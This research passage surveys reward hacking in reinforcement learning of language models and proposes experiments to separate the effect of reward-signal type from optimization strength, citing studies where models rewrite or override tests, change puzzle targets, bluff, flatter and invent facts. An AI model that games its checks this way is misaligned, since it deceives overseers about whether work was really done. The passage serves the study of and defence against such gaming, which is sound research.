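Payoffs at the start of training don't fully determine whether a model guesses, however. Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, studied rewards that give a fixed amount $b$ for a response nobody checks and a larger amount $r$ for an attempt that passes a check. For example, a model might earn $b$ for calling a program correct, or $r$ for calling it buggy and supplying an input that makes it fail. If such attempts succeed with probability $p$, they pay more on average when

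$$\frac{pr}{b} > 1$$

The same comparison applies to abstention. In one condition, "I don't know" earned $b$ on grade-school maths problems, and the starting model was right 70.1% of the time when it answered. The model should therefore keep answering while $b$ is below about 70% of the reward for a right answer. Across seven conditions covering logic, code and maths, no run that started with a ratio above 1 ended with the model giving the unchecked response almost every time.

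When the ratio was just below 1, the outcome depended on whether the reward increased as the model improved. An experiment on a logic task compared a real checker with a lottery that rewarded attempts at random, at the starting model's success rate. Both therefore began with the same average reward and a ratio of 0.95. Under the lottery, all four runs collapsed into bluffing, with the model claiming that conclusions followed from the given facts when they didn't. Under the checker, honesty fell in all four runs and then recovered to between 68% and 85%, because the model's attempts succeeded more often as training went on.

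Increasing the reward for attempts did not always help. At a ratio of 3, two code models recognized only 45% and 52% of correct programs as correct, because training had pushed them too far toward finding bugs. Earlier training also affected honesty. On a harder version of the logic task, models that first trained on a higher reward stayed at least 67% honest after the researchers lowered it. Models that trained on the lower reward from the start fell to between 4% and 15% honest and recovered to no more than 47% within 160 steps.

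These results complicate the optimization explanation. In the checked runs at 0.95, there was more bluffing during the dip than later in training, so training longer on the same programmatic reward reduced the gaming.

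## Experiments that could separate the two explanations

To separate the explanations, researchers would have to vary the type of reward signal and the strength of optimization independently, while keeping the tasks, the starting model and the measure of success the same. The table lists five designs that could do this, at least in part, and the expected result of each.

| Design | If the type of signal matters | If optimization strength matters | If the two interact |
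|---|---|---|---|
| Factorial: a programmatic check and a learned imitation of it, each at several strengths | More hard gaming under the programmatic check at every strength | Similar curves for both signals, rising with strength | Similar results at low strength that diverge at high strength |
| Missing cells: light training on a programmatic check, long training on a preference model | Hard gaming early in the first, only soft gaming in the second | Little hard gaming in the first, plenty in the second | Little in the first, and less in the second than in an equally long programmatic run |
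| Planted flaws with equal starting probability | The flaw in the programmatic check spreads faster | Both spread at similar speeds, and more rollouts find both sooner | Speeds differ only under loose limits |
| Example exploits supplied at the start | Programmatic runs still hack more | Light runs now hack too, under both signals | The signals differ only in heavy runs |
| One property of the signal changed at a time | Hard gaming changes at equal strength | Little change, unless the property affects what the policy samples | The change matters only in long runs |

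### A programmatic check and its imitation

*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) describes a task that would suit a factorial experiment, which tests every combination of its factors. The model receives two Python files, one with a puzzle from the number game Countdown and one with a test of the answer. The model can solve the puzzle, but it can also change the target number or rewrite the test so that it always passes. A separate program checks the answer against the original puzzle, which gives an exact true score that is not used in training.

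One arm of the experiment would use the test's verdict as the reward, and the other would use a second model's prediction of that verdict. To train the second model, researchers would sample 100,000 responses from the starting model, run the test on each, and teach the second model to predict the verdict from the text. They would then freeze it and round its predictions to yes or no, so that both rewards are binary. Both arms would use the same GRPO settings for 100, 400 and 1,600 updates of 256 rollouts, with and without a KL penalty. If the learning rate is constant, each arm needs only one 1,600-update run per KL setting, because its checkpoints can supply the two shorter lengths.

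If $H$ is the share of rollouts that hack, $P$ the programmatic signal and $L$ the learned one, the interaction is

$$(H_{P,\text{heavy}} - H_{L,\text{heavy}}) - (H_{P,\text{light}} - H_{L,\text{light}})$$

Suppose light training leads to hacking in 2% of rollouts under the test and 1% under the imitation, and heavy training leads to 60% and 20%. The gap between the two signals then grows from 1 to 40 percentage points. That is an interaction of 39 points, and neither explanation is enough by itself to account for it.

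The main difficulty is that an imitation copies the check's flaws along with its correct verdicts. But it can only copy flaws that appear in its training data. An exploit that the starting model produces once in 100,000 responses would appear there about once, which is too rare to learn from. The imitation will also make new errors on unfamiliar text. Researchers could distinguish copied flaws from new ones by scoring every rollout in both arms with the check, the imitation and the true score. If the check and the imitation both accept an exploit, the imitation probably copied the flaw, and if only the imitation accepts it, the flaw is new.

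A second pair of arms would also help. The programmatic arm would use the true score as its check, and the learned arm would use a model trained to imitate that score. The programmatic check would have no errors to exploit, so any hard gaming in the learned arm would come from errors in the imitation.

### Studies that ran part of the factorial

The closest published experiment is in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. The researchers trained two small Qwen2.5 models on grade-school maths problems. The reward came either from a rule that matched the final answer or from a language-model judge given the correct answer. They repeated each run with no limit on drift, with a KL penalty, and with gradient regularization, which penalizes large gradients to avoid policies whose reward depends on very particular outputs. Before training,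 the models solved 3.0% and 37.5% of the test problems.

| Model size | Limit on training | Accuracy after training on the rule | Accuracy after training on the judge | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion parameters | None | 52.1% | 20.7% | 31.4 points |
| 0.5 billion parameters | KL penalty | 44.2% | 24.2% | 20.0 points |
| 0.5 billion parameters | Gradient regularization | 56.2% | 41.0% | 15.2 points |
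| 1.5 billion parameters | None | 72.9% | 1.9% | 71.0 points |
| 1.5 billion parameters | KL penalty | 72.4% | 55.5% | 16.9 points |
| 1.5 billion parameters | Gradient regularization | 75.7% | 67.8% | 7.9 points |

Removing the KL penalty did great damage under the learned signal and little or none under the programmatic one, widening the gap between them by 11.4 points for the smaller model and 54.1 for the larger one. Signal type and optimization strength therefore interacted, but in the opposite direction from the familiar pattern.

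The experiment can't settle the question because the judge gave graded scores and had flaws that the rule lacked, instead of imitating the rule. The researchers also measured accuracy by answer matching, which would not have revealed an exploit of the rule. They varied the limits on training rather than its length, and only the smaller model's maths results are averaged over several runs. They also saw mild gaming under the rule, whose reward included points for correct formatting. Without regularization, the smaller model focused too much on those points at the expense of accuracy.

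*Right in the Right Way* (2026) compared three rewards on Countdown-Code: the hackable test alone, the test plus a learned adversarial reward, and the exact true score. With the test alone, the policy quickly learned to exploit it. With the learned reward added, there was very little hacking and accuracy nearly matched that of the run on the true score, even though 10% of the training demonstrations contained hacks. A learned component therefore reduced hard gaming with a programmatic check still in place. The study didn't test the learned reward alone, so it doesn't show how a policy would behave with only that reward.

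### Filling the missing cells

The second design is simpler because it needs only the two combinations that developers have mostly skipped. To optimize a programmatic reward lightly, researchers could use unit tests that the model can overwrite and copy the scale of R1's preference stage, about 205,000 rollouts with a KL penalty. To optimize a preference reward heavily, they could freeze a preference model and train against it without a KL penalty for about 5.3 million rollouts, as many as R1-Zero had. They would have to continue the preference run even after the answers became long and flattering.

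Researchers normally use preference models where no exact measure of success exists. They could instead train on maths problems, with the preference model supplying the whole reward and the known answers used only for measurement. They could then easily distinguish a well-written wrong solution from a string of symbols that the preference model happens to score highly.

If the long run produced no hard gaming, the preference model might have no exploit to find, or the policy might have failed to find it. Searching for exploits directly could help to decide between these. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* recommends fuzzing verifiers before training, which means feeding them large numbers of unusual inputs to see what they accept. If fuzzing the preference model turned up nonsense that outscored good answers, and the policy never used it, then hard gaming was absent because the policy hadn't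 explored enough to find the exploit.

### Two flaws with the same starting probability

The third design plants one flaw in each signal. For example, the programmatic check could accept any answer that contains a certain odd phrase. Researchers would train the learned verifier on data that labels answers containing a different phrase as correct, then confirm that it accepts that phrase as reliably as the programmatic check accepts its own. Swapping the phrases in half of the runs would cancel out any difference between the phrases. The researchers would measure discovery by the number of rollouts before the first rewarded exploit, and spread by the number of updates the exploit takes to grow from 1% of rollouts to 50%.

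Both phrases must have the same starting probability, which is hard to measure when the behaviour is rare. If it occurs in 1 in 1,000 responses, a sample of 100,000 contains about 100 cases, enough to estimate the rate to within about 20%. If it occurs in 1 in 100,000, the same precision requires 10 million responses.

EleutherAI's *reward hacking indicators* tests a way to estimate exploit rates with less compute. The researchers gave a model the opening words of a line of reasoning that led toward an exploit, let it finish, and corrected for how unlikely it was to have written those words itself. At the first checkpoint, this method estimated an exploit rate of 3 in a billion, while ordinary sampling gave about 3 in 10,000. The estimate was low because most early exploits came from innocent reasoning that happened to produce exploitative code. Researchers who want equal starting probabilities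 should therefore plant exploits that the model uses often enough to count directly.

Matching the flaws' starting probabilities exactly is not enough, because a flaw that more prompts share tends to spread further. *Wrong the Same Way* showed this with a tiny model that answered 64 multiplication problems. Before training, wrong answers made up 12.8% of the answers the check accepted, averaged over problems. After training, they made up 2.5% if each wrong answer worked on only one problem, and 16.0% if the same wrong answer worked on all 64. When the learning rate was three times as high, the share for the wrong answer that worked on all 64 rose by 60 percentage points instead of 3.

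The flaws in the learned verifier and the programmatic check should work on the same number of prompts. If the learned verifier accepted its phrase on every prompt and the programmatic check accepted its own on only a few, the learned signal would look more exploitable just because its flaw applied more widely.

### Supplying the exploit

In the fourth design, researchers fine-tune the starting model on a few examples of an exploit, so it doesn't have to discover the exploit during training. If light training normally produces no hard gaming because it samples too few responses to find an exploit, hard gaming should now appear in light runs too. If it still doesn't, something other than the difficulty of discovery was also preventing it.

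Khalifa and colleagues have done this for a programmatic check. When they trained eight models on Countdown-Code directly, only two learned to hack. They then fine-tuned the other models on about 15,600 solutions by o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, which cheated in about 1.2% of them. In the reinforcement learning that followed, hacking started near zero but peaked at 80% to 90% in Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B. Llama 3.1 8B stayed near zero despite seeing the same examples, so something other than discovery must have kept it from hacking.

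The number of hacked examples also matters. In another test, Khalifa and colleagues kept the fine-tuning set at 2,000 solutions and made 5%, 10% or 20% of them hacks. Llama 3.2 3B eventually hacked in about 80% of responses whatever the share of hacks, and reached that rate sooner when the share was higher. Qwen2.5-3B levelled off at about 19% of responses with the lowest share and at roughly half with the other two. A comparison of signals would therefore need the same share of hacks for both signals, preferably a low one, to make differences between them easier to detect.

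Examples also teach a particular exploit. Qwen2.5-7B, which was given examples of o4-mini's hacks, almost always overrode the test. Qwen2.5-3B, trained without examples, changed the target to a number it could reach. For a fair comparison, the supplied exploit has to work against both signals. Rewriting a test file, for instance, has no effect on the score from a judge that isn't given the file.

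### Changing one property at a time

The fifth design breaks "programmatic" into the properties that usually come with it. A set of programming problems would do for all of them.

- **Binary or graded:** reward a program only if it passes every test, or in proportion to the share of tests it passes.
- **Noise:** reverse a random 10% of verdicts.
- **Coverage:** leave some of the tests out of the reward and use them only for measurement.
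- **Write access:** let the program redefine the function that runs the tests, or lock it.

*Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation* (2026) made the first comparison with several base models and two algorithms, one of them GRPO. It found that the share of tests passed is a poor guide to how close a program is to being correct. A brute-force shortcut can pass many tests, while a program that needs only a minor fix may pass few. A graded programmatic reward can thus favour shortcuts that an all-or-nothing reward would reject.

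Wu and Tang (2026), in *From Rebound to Remedy*, trained two models with 3 to 4 billion parameters on medium and hard programming problems. They varied whether the models could rewrite the tests and kept the reward the same. When the models could rewrite the tests, both went through the same three phases in all five runs. At first, many of their responses rewrote the tests, but the new tests contained checks that their own programs failed. After about 10 steps, they mostly tried to solve the problems. From about step 25, they went back to rewriting the tests, this time with print statements that could not fail, and this came to dominate.

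Hard gaming appeared under a programmatic check after very little training, as the signal explanation predicts for the light programmatic cell. But these models tried to rewrite the tests from the first step, so they hardly had to explore. The result doesn't show how soon a policy would find a rare exploit.

Wu and Tang also showed why honest success has to be equal across arms. One of the two models kept solving easier problems and never went back to hacking. When they limited how many correct solutions could contribute to each update, hacking returned sooner, and lower limits brought it back sooner still. Changing test coverage also affects honest success, because adding tests removes accepted errors but makes honest solutions harder to find. Researchers could compensate by choosing problems that give the starting model the same true success rate in each arm.

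It also matters which errors a check covers, not just what percentage. In another experiment in *Wrong the Same Way*, the check accepted one wrong answer that worked on every problem and another that was specific to each problem. The researchers repaired the check in two ways that removed equal numbers of accepted errors. Removing the error shared by every problem left the model 8 points more accurate than removing the problem-specific ones at one learning rate, and 38 points more accurate at a higher one.

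### How many runs it takes

A small experiment can easily miss a rare exploit. If the starting model produces an exploit once in 100,000 responses, the discovery formula gives a 9.5% chance of seeing it in a run of 10,000 rollouts. The chance that five such runs all miss it is

$$(1-10^{-5})^{50{,}000} \approx 0.61$$

So an experimenter who did five short runs and found nothing would have learned very little. A comparison of two signals is even easier to misread. If both signals are equally open to this exploit and each gets five runs, there is about a 48% chance that it appears under only one of them. A researcher needs about 300,000 rollouts to have a 95% chance of seeing the exploit under a given signal.

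Small laboratories can use fewer rollouts by planting a more common exploit. An exploit with a probability of 1 in 10,000 is as likely to turn up in 53,000 rollouts as a one-in-a-million exploit is in 5.3 million. This substitution preserves the chance of discovery but not the effect of a KL penalty, which restrains a common exploit less.

The number of separate runs also matters, because an exploit may take over in one run and not in another with the same settings. Suppose it takes over in 6 of 10 runs under one signal and 2 of 10 under the other. If the signals made no difference, chance would still produce a gap at least that large about 17% of the time. If the true rates are 60% and 20%, an experiment needs about 23 runs per arm for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Testing two signals at two penalty settings requires four arms, or 92 runs.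 At 1,600 updates per run, that is about 38 million rollouts, roughly seven times as many as R1-Zero had, but the models could be far smaller and their answers far shorter. Deng and colleagues' 325 SimHack runs suggest that an academic group could manage this many runs, though not necessarily runs this long.

### Equal strength and agreed measures

Researchers can't match every measure of optimization strength at once, because two arms with the same number of rollouts may end at different KL distances. The best compromise is probably to give both arms the same number of rollouts, record the KL divergence throughout, and plot hacking against each measure. If the arms' curves differ when plotted against rollouts but coincide when plotted against KL, the type of signal affects how fast the policy moves but not how much it hacks at a given distance.

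A stronger KL penalty doesn't always reduce gaming, either. In the multiplication experiment, when each accepted error worked on only one problem, training without a penalty made those errors rarer. A strong penalty cancelled this improvement and cut accuracy from 97.8% to 82.1%. Researchers should therefore vary the penalty and the length of training separately.

Experimenters should also define soft and hard gaming before they see any results. A workable rule is to count a response as hard gaming if it earns full reward, fails the true objective, and either matches a listed exploit or contains no attempt at the task. The last condition is meant to exclude honest mistakes. EleutherAI at first counted a response as a hack whenever it passed a weak verifier and failed a secure one, but many of these responses were buggy programs whose errors the weak tests missed. The definition also shouldn't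 depend on whether the model writes about cheating, since most of the earliest exploits in EleutherAI's later study involved no such reasoning.

Measuring soft gaming requires a control run trained on the true score, because features such as length can increase even when the reward doesn't overvalue them. If answers get 40% longer in the main run and 30% longer in the control, only the extra 10 percentage points suggest soft gaming. Researchers could measure confidence, flattery and formatting in the same way. Raters who don't know which run produced a response could also look for kinds of gaming that the researchers didn't think to measure.

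### Test environments that already exist

The best-developed environments cover different parts of these designs.

*Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) provides three environments for Qwen3-4B and runs each experiment with ten seeds. The first is a coding environment where the model can overwrite the function that runs the tests. Before training, the model hacked or tried to hack in 0.09% of responses there, which is rare but frequent enough to measure. The second rewards agreement with a doctor's answer but gives half credit for agreeing with a patient's wrong guess, which encourages flattery. The third rewards biographies partly for the number of facts they contain, which encourages the model to make facts up.

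In djinn, EleutherAI's collection of coding problems, each type of exploit has a check vulnerable only to that type, so it is easy to change one flaw at a time. In *reward hacking indicators*, however, four types did not appear in early sampling, so not every type would suit a study of how models discover exploits.

*Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) reports a 135-million-parameter model's initial hack rate in each of six toy environments. Some of the hacks earn graded rewards. For example, one earns 0.1 for each different intensifier (a word such as "very"), up to 0.3.

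*Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* presents four "vulnerability games", including one with a flawed metric and one with a reward the model can tamper with. According to IBM Research's *How the wrong training environment can teach AI models to misbehave*, models found some of the exploits by chance and then amplified them, whereas gaming the flawed metric earned reward from the start. The researchers also counted how many steps an exploit took to become a model's main strategy, and the planted-flaw design needs this measure of spread.

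| Environment | Useful for | Still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Countdown-Code (Khalifa and colleagues) | Exact true score, editable test, controlled doses of example exploits | A learned imitation of the test, and any soft gaming |
| Coding environment (Wong and colleagues) | A rare exploit that the model finds without prompting | A learned counterpart to the tests |
| Medical and biography environments (Wong and colleagues) | Soft gaming with the same model and a similar recipe | The same task as the coding environment |
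| djinn (EleutherAI) | Many separate flaws and a secure check | Reliable hacking by Qwen models without prompting |
| Multiplication (*Wrong the Same Way*) | Exact probabilities for every response | Realistic answers, and exploits the model finds for itself |
| Toy environments (*Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*) | Graded rewards and known starting rates | Larger models |
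| Vulnerability games (*Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training*) | Exploits found by chance beside gaming that pays at once | The same task for each vulnerability |

The exact-reward testbed of November 2026 adds soft gaming with a computable true score, but its policies have no more than about 4 billion parameters. Experiments on larger models are also possible. Yudelson and Ivanov, in *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, trained Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS 120b on a varied set of hackable coding environments, and both learned to hack reliably, including in environments unlike those used in training. Golechha, Black and Bloom, of the UK AI Security Institute, released the code, data and model checkpoints for *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, so other groups could add a learned reward to an existing setup.

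The hardest gap to fill is the lack of a single task that allows both kinds of gaming. Researchers could build one from programming problems by letting the model overwrite the tests and adding a small bonus that grows with the length of its explanation. Under the same reward, the model could then gradually write longer explanations, tamper with the tests, or do one after the other. Replacing the tests and the bonus with a reward model trained to predict their combined score would show whether the order in which the two kinds of gaming appear depends on the type of signal.
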